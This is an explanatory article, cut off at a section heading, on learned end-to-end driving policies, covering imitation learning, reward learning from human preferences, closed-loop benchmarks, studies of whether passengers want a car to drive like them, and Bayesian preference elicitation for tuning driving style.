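# Interpretability and Personalisation of Learned Autonomous Driving Policies

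## What is a learned driving policy, and what does human feedback change in it?

A learned driving policy is a trained model that turns what a car senses into a planned path, or directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers train such models mostly on recordings of people driving, and sometimes adjust them afterwards using human judgements about which driving is better. Nobody writes down the rules the model follows, so it can be hard to find out why it braked, waited or changed lane. The model also learns its driving style from many other people, and that style may not suit the passenger. Interpretability methods are meant to explain a policy's decisions, and personalisation methods are meant to adapt its behaviour to the passenger.

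Older self-driving software divides the work among modules. One detects cars and pedestrians, another predicts where they will go, and another plans a path. Engineers specify by hand what each module passes to the next. An end-to-end policy replaces these interfaces with a single network that runs from sensor input to planned path. The idea dates back to at least 2017, when *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues) compared a modular pipeline with two end-to-end networks in simulation.

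Such a network can work with few inputs. The camera-only policy in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) takes in the current image from one front camera, the image from one second earlier, the car's own speed and, optionally, points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. The output is a trajectory, the sequence of positions the car plans to occupy over the next few seconds. A common format is eight positions spread over four seconds. A separate controller then operates the steering wheel and pedals to follow the trajectory.

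A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a driving model that takes in images and text and produces text and a trajectory. The output text, called written reasoning or chain-of-thought, may name the hazards in view and justify a manoeuvre.

Both kinds of policy are now in cars that people can buy. *物理AI重塑智驾* (巨潮WAVE, 2026) reports that one network replaced some 300,000 lines of hand-written code in version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in North America in March 2024. The Chinese carmaker XPeng began fully rolling out its second-generation VLA system on 22 September 2026 (Gasgoo, *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup with XOS 6.3.0*, 2026). XPeng uses the same model in robotaxis, which may now run on test roads in Guangzhou with no safety driver at the wheel (孙, *小鹏汽车第二代VLA大模型已实现L2至L4能力贯通*, 2026). Tests in Germany, the Netherlands and France began in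 July, and *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (凤凰网科技, 2026) lists driving-style optimisation among the features XPeng still plans to add.

In August 2026, Nvidia, which supplies carmakers, announced Alpamayo 2 Super, a VLA model with 34 billion parameters. Nvidia shrinks it to about 2 billion parameters for use in a car. Another software layer then chooses between the smaller model's trajectory and one from a conventional planner, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's event report, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

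Mercedes-Benz developed its city-driving assistant, MB.Drive Assist Pro, with Nvidia. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, dates the start of its American early-access programme to December 2026, in selected Californian cities. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must keep watching the road. La Rocco, in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, recalls an earlier ride in San Jose in which the car tended to wait a little longer, left gaps unused and kept strictly to the speed limit. Some passengers would welcome this, while others would want to go faster. They prefer different driving styles, meaning how someone drives within what is possible, including speed, following distance, strength of braking and readiness to overtake.

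### Imitation and the average driver

In imitation learning, engineers collect recordings of what human drivers saw and where they then went, and train a network to plan a path close to the recorded one. The simplest form is called behaviour cloning. It needs examples of driving but no definition of good driving, and it now takes little compute. KE:SAI trained its policy on about 1,800 hours of public recordings in under a day, on one machine with eight processors.

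Training a network to minimise the squared distance to recorded driving causes trouble when drivers respond differently to the same situation. Suppose a hundred drivers come up behind a cyclist, and eighty stay behind while twenty move out two metres to pass. The network does best by predicting the mean, a sideways shift of 0.4 metres. No driver chose that path, and it neither follows the cyclist nor passes safely. The same happens at forks in the road, where, as KE:SAI explains, the averaged path runs between the lanes.

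Newer policies avoid the blended path by generating trajectories. A diffusion model, for instance, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a trajectory, so it can in principle represent both manoeuvres and commit to one. This repairs the geometry but does nothing for the passenger. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the recorded driving as a mixture of styles:

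P_data(x) = Σ w_i · P_i(x)

Here x is a trajectory, P_i is the distribution of trajectories from drivers of style i, and w_i is the share of that style in the data. A model that reproduced the mixture perfectly would stay behind the cyclist four times out of five, regardless of who was in the car. Li and colleagues argue that, in practice, generative models mostly produce the frequent manoeuvres, and produce the rarer ones only if sampled a great many times.

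Another weakness of copying, which matters for explanation, is that training favours whatever cue lowers the error most easily. Cars mostly keep to their current speed, so a policy that receives its own speed can do well by assuming that speed will continue, and will then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. Route points offer a similar shortcut, and a policy may steer towards one even when the point lies off the road. KE:SAI therefore withholds the car's speed until the network has learned to interpret the scene, and leaves route points out of three-quarters of the samples in the last stage of training.

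In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a score instead of the recording. It acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Training makes the actions that lead to more reward more probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a mapping from each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. It gives the aim as maximising the policy's expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards with later rewards discounted.

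That reward is difficult to write well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) began with a typical hand-written one: minus 10 for a collision, minus 1 for a lane change, and a bonus for driving near the speed limit. Ten lane changes therefore carry the same penalty as a crash. Nobody believes they are equally bad, but any other figure would be hard to defend too, and a policy trained hard enough on a faulty reward will exploit the fault.

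### Training against human judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people. It usually starts from a policy that can already drive. Engineers generate many short stretches of driving with this policy, show them to people in pairs and ask which they prefer. These choices are one form of preference data, which also includes ratings and the corrections people make while riding.

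Next, the engineers fit a reward model, a second network that assigns a score R to any stretch of driving. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The lower-scoring option always has some chance of winning, so the formula allows for careless or undecided labellers. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

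The policy then goes back into reinforcement learning with the reward model supplying the rewards. This step carries a risk. People's choices taught the reward model to rank a limited set of clips, and training can push the policy into driving that resembles none of them, where a high score may be an accident. Engineers therefore keep the new policy close to the original. Li and colleagues add an imitation term to the training loss:

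loss = L_RL + α · L_BC

L_RL is the reinforcement learning term. L_BC grows when the new policy gives a low probability to actions that the original policy would have taken, and α sets its weight. The paper gives two reasons for keeping the new policy close to the original. The feedback data are far smaller than the original training data, and a hand-designed reward captures only part of what people want from driving. If trained on the reward alone, the policy could lose some of its general ability.

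Some methods don't use a reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred trajectory and lowering that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the original policy. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the score R(x) becomes β · log(π(x)/π_original(x)), where π(x) is the probability that the policy gives to trajectory x and β is a constant that controls how far the policy may move from the original. *DriveDPO* (2025) applies the method to end-to-end driving to improve safety rather than to suit personal preferences. Li and colleagues also avoid a learned reward. They score each planned trajectory by its distance from the one a human driver of the desired style took in the same scene.

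The learned reward depends a good deal on whose choices it is fitted to. If half the labellers prefer the car that overtakes and half prefer the car that waits, the best-fitting scores for the two are equal, and training favours neither. Pooling feedback averages people's preferences, so a policy meant to suit a particular passenger needs feedback kept separate by person, or at least by driving style.

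The lane-change study by Wang and colleagues was an early attempt to adapt a driving policy using human feedback. Its simulated car received the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles from SUMO, a traffic simulator, instead of camera images, and chose among five actions, such as moving left or slowing down. The researchers collected 6,000 sets of clips from a pretrained policy and showed them to people who favoured either conservative or aggressive lane changes and who could abstain from judging a set. They fitted a separate reward model for each group and retrained the pretrained policy once with each model, freezing the layers that process the traffic data and adjusting only the last two.

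The driving changed in the intended direction. With a parked car blocking the lane, the aggressive version made 49.1% more of its lane changes within 40 metres of the vehicle ahead than the original policy did, and the conservative version made 6.7% more beyond 40 metres. In moving traffic, the corresponding figures were 27.4% and 35.5%. This is weak evidence of personalisation, because Wang and colleagues took the 40-metre threshold from the labels. Aggressive labellers had mostly chosen lane changes within that distance, and conservative labellers had mostly chosen changes beyond it. The test therefore confirms that the policy learned from the labels. Wang and colleagues don't report checking whether the labellers preferred the retrained car, and each reward represented a group of labellers rather than an individual.

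The frozen layers show that human feedback in this scheme serves to shift the policy's choice among manoeuvres it can already perform. The policy has learned to read traffic and avoid crashes before it receives any of this feedback.

### What people can give as feedback

Comparisons are popular because they are easy. Kaufmann and colleagues note that someone who rates single clips, say from one to five, has no reference point and must stay consistent from one clip to the next, whereas in a pair, each clip is a reference point for the other. But a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so the reward model may attribute the preference to the wrong feature. If people chose the clips in which the car kept a long distance, and those also happened to be the slow ones, the model may learn to reward slow driving.

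Demonstrations provide much more information, because every second of the recording shows what the driver did. However, many different rewards are consistent with the same drive, so a demonstration cannot identify the one the driver had in mind. People also do not always drive the way they would want a machine to drive them.

A takeover occurs when the person in the car overrides the system with a pedal, the wheel or a speed setting. Takeovers take no extra effort to collect, since they happen in ordinary use, and they come from the passenger whose preferences matter. But they are ambiguous. Someone who presses the accelerator may find the car timid, or may have noticed that the driver behind is waving them on. Li and colleagues sorted takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used only those that concerned driving style to find scenes that reveal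 it. They then had to tag the right moment in each scene, because a frame tagged too early comes before the action that reveals style, and one tagged too late shows the action already under way. A ride without takeovers is even harder to interpret, since the passenger may have liked the driving or just tolerated it.

### How researchers test a policy

Open-loop testing compares planned trajectories with a recording. The policy never meets the consequences of its plan. Closed-loop testing lets the policy drive, so that its actions, mistakes included, change what happens next. For reasons of safety researchers do most of it in simulation. Three names recur in the literature:

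- CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving and the most widely used platform for closed-loop tests.
- Bench2Drive is a set of 220 CARLA routes covering 44 kinds of interactive scenario, as *SparseDriveV2* (2026) summarises it. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of a route completed by a penalty for each infraction, and its success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in time and without infractions.
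- NAVSIM takes real recordings, asks the policy for one plan and simulates the car along it for four seconds while the other traffic replays as recorded. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the surrounding cars do not react, so the test lies between open and closed loop.

Under Bench2Drive's rules a car that finishes its route but hits another vehicle (factor 0.6) and runs a red light (factor 0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. NAVSIM's main score, the PDM Score, has a similar build:

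PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. A zero on either makes the whole score zero. TTC measures the margin before a possible collision, C comfort and EP progress along the route. A second version of NAVSIM adds terms for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), it also shifts and rotates the car's starting position to test whether the policy recovers.

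These composite scores exist because distance from the recorded path is a poor guide to how well a policy drives. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, gathered published results for seven methods and found no significant correlation between distance error and driving score. UniAD, a much-cited end-to-end network, had the smallest error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score. The PDM Score was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score, though over only eight methods.

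Closed-loop scores also need careful interpretation. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that, across eight models, Bench2Drive's comfort score had a 0.97 correlation with the time a car spent standing still, since a stationary car does not jolt its passengers. It also found that the benchmark's standard controller often discarded the network's steering and aimed at the next route point instead, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. With this override disabled on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of VAD, a comparable network, hardly changed. The network's internals therefore cannot explain UniAD's steering in frames where the controller discarded its output.

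None of these scores accounts for differences between passengers. The comfort limits are based on recordings of expert drivers, so a ride gets the same score whether the passenger is prone to car sickness or late for a train. The best configuration in *Driving on Registers* scored 94.6 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM, which is very good by that measure, but the score does not measure whether a particular passenger would like the driving.

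### What "personalised" and "interpretable" mean

A policy is personalised if its behaviour changes with the passenger in the way that passenger wants. A car with several distinct driving modes does not meet this definition if its owner would not have picked any of them. Nor does a car that drives the same way for everyone, even if that happens to suit its owner perfectly.

A policy is interpretable if a person can learn the real reasons for its actions. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced an action, and plausible if it sounds convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

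An explanation of a policy's behaviour can be plausible but false. When the policy that extrapolates its own speed slows down in a thickening queue, an onlooker might say that it noticed the brake lights ahead, but it may only be continuing a deceleration that had already begun. A causal test can settle this by removing the brake lights from the image, holding the car's speed and everything else fixed, and checking whether the plan changes. The problem is more pressing with VLA models because they generate their own explanations. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

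How much explanation is enough depends on who is asking. Engineers want to understand a type of behaviour, such as why the policy brakes late behind lorries and whether different training data would fix it. They have time, and they can work with graphs of internal features that nobody else would understand. A crash investigator asks about one event. The answer must be based on what the car recorded and hold up if challenged by people with money at stake. In a car with a selection layer like Nvidia's, it must also establish which planner's trajectory the car followed. A passenger has a second or two, and mostly wants to know what the car is about to do and whether to step in. One short sentence may be enough for that, but the passenger has almost no way to check whether it is true.

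## Do passengers want the car to drive as they do?

The simplest way to personalise a car would be to record its owner's driving and train the policy to copy it. Much of the research assumes that owners would like the result. For example, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *STAGE* that people would expect an automated car's style to closely resemble their own driving habits. Experiments since 2016 have given this assumption mixed support. Some people like their own style, but many prefer a gentler one when they are not driving.

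### Riding in a disguised copy of one's own driving

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the assumption by having people ride in a simulated car that repeated their own driving, without telling them the driving was theirs. The 15 participants were students, mostly aged 18 to 24. They sat at a table with a steering wheel and pedals, facing a classroom projection screen, and drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway or turning at a stop light. They came back at a later date as passengers for six of the tasks, which the researchers had combined into four tests.

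Participants experienced every test in four driving styles, in random order: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. To disguise people's own driving, the researchers changed the scenery and the surrounding cars, reordered the tasks and smoothed out small swerves caused by the simulator's oversensitive steering. A pilot had shown that such quirks could reveal whose driving it was. One person recognised their own stop at an intersection because the stiff brake had made them stop too early.

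Participants rated each style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also computed a defensiveness score for each style. They took measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at an intersection, put them on a common scale and averaged them.

On average, people preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, though the difference was significant in only two of the four tests. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style in at least one test. In one of the tests without a significant difference, the car ahead slowed and forced a lane change. There, the average choice was more aggressive than people's own driving, and several participants had driven more cautiously than the defensive car.

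Participants were often wrong about their own driving style. Across the tests, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, which in turn had a correlation of only 0.40 with that of their actual style. One participant said their own replayed driving left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably". Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

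The same interview asked about both preference and similarity, so the 0.86 could also mean that people called a ride similar to their own driving because they liked it. The sample was also very small. The main significance test used about 60 data points from 15 people, although answers from the same person are not independent. The simulator also didn't move, so nobody felt the braking or the turns.

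### Evidence for one's own style

Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016), in *Should my car drive as I do?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about copying. They recorded people overtaking in three highway situations in a simulator at DLR, the German aerospace centre, and sorted the recordings into four styles for each situation. The same people then returned to supervise an automated car and name the style they preferred. Most chose their own style or a similar one, but everyone disliked styles with small safety margins and high acceleration.

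*Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner, 2017) describes the DLR method in more detail. Participants overtook 25 times in each situation so that researchers could identify a representative manoeuvre for each driver, and were due to return three months later. In the second phase, 35 people picked the best and worst from sets of styles that included their own. According to the abstract, many liked their own style, but not in every situation, and the great majority liked certain standard styles.

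The other study researchers often cite in favour of matching is Ma and Zhang's *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles* (2021). They used a questionnaire to recruit 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers, excluding everyone in between. Half of each group rode in an aggressive simulated car, which averaged about 52 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the other half rode in a defensive one, which averaged 45 mph. No one rode in both cars or in one that copied their own driving.

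Participants reported higher trust, comfort and preference when the car's driving style matched their own, but the effect was larger for defensive drivers. On a preference scale from 0 to 8, defensive drivers gave the defensive car 6.00 and the aggressive car 4.13. Aggressive drivers gave the aggressive car 6.38 and the defensive car 5.50, a small difference given the uncertainty in groups of eight. Aggressive drivers also felt equally safe in both cars. The study is therefore stronger evidence that defensive drivers dislike an aggressive car than that aggressive drivers need one.

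### Evidence for gentler driving

Yusof, Karjanto and colleagues (2016), in *The exploration of autonomous vehicle driving styles*, used a real car and the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a human driver stands in for the automation. Assertive and defensive drivers experienced an assertive style, a defensive style and one modelled on light rail. Participants preferred the defensive style, and the results suggested that assertive drivers may not want an assertive car.

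Two newer simulator studies had similar results. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of steering along rural roads, including an imitation of the participant's own. People preferred a more passive style, and the researchers could not confirm that they wanted the car to imitate them. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people adjusted the car on a touchscreen instead of being offered finished styles. The resulting drives were slower and smoother than the participants' own, with longer gaps to the car ahead and a more central position in the lane. Some of these differences may come from the control software, since participants could adjust settings such as following distance and acceleration,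 but the study lists no setting for lane position.

In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023), 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drove a route on a German motorway, then rode it again in the passenger seat of a cautious automated car with a safety driver. Comfort, on a scale from −3 to 3, averaged 2.26 among the 23 people whose own driving resembled the car's and 1.83 among the 19 who drove more aggressively. Ratings of safety did not depend on the difference in style. The comfort result weakly supports copying the passenger's style, because the car had one style, nobody experienced a car more aggressive than themselves, and only three participants counted as aggressive drivers.

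### Why the studies disagree

A cautious driver may like a cautious car because it drives as they do or because it drives gently. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from fast drivers, which is limited. They seem to tolerate cautious driving fairly well, though perhaps not driving as cautious as the motorway car's.

In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) gave 103 people written descriptions of journeys, rather than putting them in a car or simulator, and asked how fast they would drive and how fast the car should.

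| Study | Setting | What represented a person's own style | What people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griesche and colleagues | Simulator, supervising the car | Recorded overtaking | Mostly their own or a similar style |
| Yusof and colleagues | Real car, human playing the automation | Driver type | Defensive driving |
| Basu and colleagues | Simulator without motion, as passenger | Disguised replay | More defensive than their own |
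| Ma and Zhang | Simulator with takeover button | Questionnaire type | A matching style, most clearly if defensive |
| Vasile and colleagues | Motorway, as passenger | Measured drive | More comfort if the car was similar |
| Haselberger and colleagues | Motion simulator | Imitation of their driving | A more passive style |
| Shah and colleagues | Motion simulator with touchscreen | Recorded drive | Slower, smoother, longer gaps |
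| Delmas and colleagues | Written scenarios | Speed they said they would drive | Slightly slower |

The person's role may explain part of the disagreement. Griesche's participants supervised the car, and Ma and Zhang's were told to watch the road and could take over by pressing a button. Someone who may have to intervene might value familiar behaviour more than a passenger does. But Shah's participants also had some control and still ended up with a gentler car.

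It also matters whether people know whose style they are judging. Basu and colleagues hid this from their participants, whereas people in the written study compared the car with their own stated speed, and the gap was only about 3 km/h on highways and secondary roads. If people like whatever they believe to be their own style, as Basu and colleagues argue, copying will look more popular in studies that tell people which style is theirs than in studies that hide it.

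A pooled analysis could help, but none seems to exist. The closest is *Comfort in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey of 51 works, mostly about physical comfort. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* that researchers use labels such as "defensive" for quite different ways of driving. This would make pooling their results difficult.

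### Why a passenger may want something else

Drivers know when they are about to brake, but passengers find out only when the car slows. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. Vasile's participants seemed aware of the difference between driving and being driven. On a scale from calm (1) to sporty (5), they rated their own driving 2.62, but thought someone sitting beside them would rate it 2.90. If the same manoeuvre feels sportier from the passenger seat, a car that copies someone's driving exactly will feel faster to them than when they drove themselves.

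Knowing the reason for a manoeuvre can make up for some of the lost control. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment in which passengers accepted harder braking once they understood that the car was giving way to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly. In their own study, they interviewed 27 people aged 61 to 88 after a ride around Delft with a hidden human driver. Comfort depended on driving style, but also on what passengers did during the ride and how used they were to the vehicle. Some felt at ease even while physically uncomfortable.

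Motion sickness is another reason to prefer gentle driving, particularly for passengers who want to read. Ten of the 42 people who began Haselberger's simulator study had to stop because they felt motion sick. The published preferences come from the remaining 32, so they leave out the people most sensitive to motion.

Trust may change what people want as they get used to the car. Delmas and colleagues fitted this line to their answers:

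preferred car speed − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

Someone with the lowest trust, 1 out of 5, would want the car to go about 8 km/h slower than they would drive, while someone with the highest trust would want almost exactly their own speed. Trust explained only 15% of the variation. The formula also comes from comparing different people at one moment, so it does not show that a nervous passenger will want a faster car after a month. Vasile and colleagues measured the same people twice and found that trust in automated systems rose slightly after one ride, from 3.47 to 3.64 out of 5.

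Not everyone wants the car to drive more slowly than they do. Delmas and colleagues describe a study in which older participants preferred an unfamiliar style that tended to be faster than their own, because age had slowed their driving. A rule that made every car drive a little more gently than its owner would not suit these people.

### One person, several preferences

In the written scenarios, heavy rain lowered the speed people preferred for the car on a highway from 125 to 104 km/h. This 21 km/h drop is about six times the average gap between the speed they preferred for the car and their own speed on the same type of road. Learning how a passenger's preferences change with the weather may therefore matter more than learning their average preferences.

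Traffic also affects how closely people want the car to match their own driving. In Basu's experiment, the gap between the style people preferred and their own style differed significantly between tests. Delmas and colleagues report that in Griesche's experiment, people favoured their own way of overtaking more strongly when another car was approaching in the left lane at 160 km/h than when that lane was empty.

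Passengers have preferences about the car's decisions as well as its speed and acceleration. After the motorway ride, 26 of Vasile's participants said they would choose the car's driving style, and 16 did not. The two groups disagreed sharply about the car's choice of lane, which scored 0.21 for comfort in the first group and −1.21 in the second. Some people wanted to move left and go faster, and others wanted the car to keep right, as German rules require.

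A passenger may also want the car to drive differently from one trip to the next, for instance when late for an appointment. *Drive My Way* (2026) therefore treats long-term preferences separately from short-term instructions. Direct evidence of how preferences vary between trips is scarce, because most experiments test each person only once or twice.

### What to ask the passenger

Vasile and colleagues asked participants to drive back along the motorway as they would like an automated car to drive, rather than in their usual style. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), they averaged 0.36, which was not significantly different from the 0.38 of their ordinary driving. Yet most of them later accepted a car that averaged 0.18. This suggests that people find it hard to demonstrate from the driver's seat what they would like as passengers, though it does not prove that the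 demonstrations misled the researchers, because many participants already drove much like that car.

A demonstration shows how a person drives, so a policy that imitates a particular driver perfectly may still be wrong for that driver as a passenger. Comparisons and takeovers are better evidence of how people want to be driven, because people make them while riding or while judging a ride. Basu, in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, therefore replaced demonstrations with choices between pairs of trajectories. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used corrections that people made while a Porsche system controlled the speed.

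Comparisons and takeovers both give an incomplete picture of what passengers want. A comparison ranks only the options offered, so Basu's participants could show which of four styles they liked best, but not what other style they might have preferred. In Ma and Zhang's study, takeovers did reflect a mismatch between the driver's style and the car's. Defensive drivers took over an average of three times in the aggressive car and once in the defensive one. But people differ greatly in how readily they take over. Of the 16 takeovers on straight, open road, one driver made nine, and 29 of the 32 participants made none.

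Demonstrations can still be a starting point. Basu and colleagues suggest learning the difference between how a person drives and how they want to be driven, which may take less feedback than learning the preference from scratch. The system would have to record the road, weather and traffic with each piece of feedback, since a passenger's choice on a dry motorway is a poor guide to what they want in the rain.

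## How can a car learn one passenger's preferences from choices and corrections?

A passenger might answer a few dozen questions about how the car should drive, and will probably take over now and then. That is far too little data to train a driving network. Researchers therefore leave most of the driving system unchanged and use the feedback to estimate a handful of numbers, often style weights that set how much speed, comfort, caution and similar aims count in the reward.

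### Comparing two trajectories

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, showed people pairs of simulated trajectories and asked which they preferred. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of features (measurable properties of a drive) and estimated the weights from the answers. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, used the same simulation with four features: staying in lane, keeping up speed, pointing along the road and avoiding collisions.

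An example with two features shows how the estimate changes. Suppose the reward depends only on journey time in seconds and peak braking in m/s²:

R = −(a × time) − (b × braking)

Here a and b are the style weights. Trajectory A takes 40 seconds and brakes at up to 3.0 m/s², while trajectory B takes 46 seconds and brakes at up to 1.5 m/s². Suppose also that there are only two types of passenger, "brisk" with weights (0.2, 0.4) and "gentle" with weights (0.1, 1.0).

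| Passenger | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | −9.2 | −9.8 | 0.35 |
| Gentle | −7.0 | −6.1 | 0.71 |

The probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry formula, and even a brisk passenger chooses B about a third of the time. Before the first question, the computer gives the two types even odds. If the passenger chooses B, Bayes' rule gives:

P(gentle | chose B) = (0.5 × 0.71) / (0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0.35) ≈ 0.67

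A gentle passenger is about twice as likely as a brisk one to choose B, so each choice of B doubles the odds in favour of "gentle". A second choice of B raises the odds from 2:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80. If the passenger then chose A, the probability would fall to 0.64. Because no single answer is decisive, a careless one has only a limited effect on the estimate.

Real passengers fall into more than two types, so the computer has to consider a continuous range of weights. Katz and colleagues start by treating every combination of weights as equally likely. After each answer, they update the probabilities with the same rule and draw a sample in which more probable combinations appear more often.

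### Choosing the next question

A question is much more useful when the two types of passenger would probably answer it differently, as with the choice between A and B. If the computer instead compared A with a trajectory that brakes just as hard but takes 46 seconds, both types would prefer A, and that choice would only lower the probability of "gentle" from 0.50 to 0.46.

Sadigh and colleagues choose questions by a method called volume removal. For each pair of trajectories, the computer predicts how likely the passenger is to choose each one, averaging over the weights that are still plausible. The smaller of the two probabilities is the pair's score, and the pair with the highest score becomes the next question. The pair A and B scores 0.47, while the less useful pair scores 0.29. In the driving simulation, the method converged on the desired reward faster than methods without question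 selection or methods that did not generate new trajectories for the questions.

However, a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score, 0.50, because the passenger has a 50% chance of choosing each, even though we learn nothing from the answer. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) still use this score but first discard pairs with practically identical features.

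Expected information gain avoids the problem. It is the uncertainty about the passenger's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the computer already knew the weights. For identical trajectories, the two uncertainties are equal, so the gain is zero. The choice between A and B has an expected gain of 0.09 bits, about seven times that of the less useful pair but well short of the full bit needed to tell the two types apart with certainty.

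The measure also favours questions that people can answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) argues that a robot that only tries to reduce its own uncertainty may ask very difficult questions, so it should also consider whether the person can answer confidently, because wrong answers and indecision slow learning. Katz and colleagues note that information gain performed better than volume removal in earlier work.

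But an informative question can still be a choice between two absurd ways of driving. Katz and colleagues show one in which the car either crashes into another vehicle repeatedly or leaves the road and starts driving backwards. The answer gives some information about how much the person cares about collisions and lanes, but none about how they would like to be driven on an ordinary trip. Katz and colleagues instead choose two sets of weights that are both plausible but clearly different, compute the best trajectory for each, and ask the person to compare the two trajectories.

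Another approach focuses on the driving that the weights produce. Two quite different sets of weights can produce nearly the same drive, and then it does not matter to the passenger which set is correct. *Active Preference Learning* (2020) therefore selects the pair with the greatest regret, meaning the loss from settling on the wrong solution, and judges the method by the robot's final behaviour. Researchers can also learn more from each question by asking which feature decided the choice, as in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018).

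### Tuning a planner by comparison

Many cars have a conventional planner that computes a trajectory by minimising a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) tuned such a planner to a passenger's taste. Its cost is travel time plus five weighted penalties: speeding up, braking, sideways acceleration, jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) along the road, and jerk across it. Safety and physical limits are separate constraints, which the weights cannot override.

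The method, preferential Bayesian optimisation, uses a Gaussian process to estimate how much the passenger would like each setting of the five weights and how uncertain each estimate is. The model assumes only that similar settings are about equally good, not that the passenger adds up features in a particular way. The computer selects the pair of settings whose better member has the highest expected rating. The car drives once with each setting, the passenger says which drive was better, and the computer updates the model and selects another pair.

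With more than three weights, the standard method needed an impractical number of drives. Theiner and colleagues therefore used human driving to give the model a starting point. They recorded 22 laps of a 2.4 km handling track by advanced drivers told to drive either comfortably or quickly. The recordings covered five driving styles. The team used four of these to build a "virtual decision-maker", which selects whichever setting produces driving more like the recordings.

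The researchers computed its rating for 3,125 settings and loaded the 243 comparisons with the largest differences into the model before the passenger answered anything. They treated these comparisons as much less reliable than the passenger's answers, so that the passenger could overrule them.

In one run, the standard method took about 60 comparisons to find a setting as good as the one the new method found in its first comparison. The researchers then ran each method five times, limited to 50 comparisons (100 settings) per run, and the new method, with its head start, consistently did better. It also mostly avoided extreme driving, whereas the standard method tried excessive speeds and needlessly slow corners. Avoiding these extremes matters because the passenger has to sit through every suggestion, good or bad.

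These experiments used a computer model as the passenger, with a preference for driving close to the fifth recorded style. The results therefore show that the method can find a known target, but not that people would like the driving. Many passengers want something other than their own driving style, so a real passenger's preferences may be further from the recorded styles than the simulated passenger's were. Fifty comparisons of full laps would also be a considerable burden, because they add up to 240 km of driving and the passenger would have to remember one lap while judging the next.

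A follow-up, *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026), reduces the number of comparisons by using the driver model's ratings directly instead of converting them into comparisons. The researchers ran 100 simulated trials before asking the passenger anything. The standard method needed 10 to 15 comparisons, or 20 to 30 drives, to match that starting point. This passenger was also simulated.

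### Saying yes or no to a lane change

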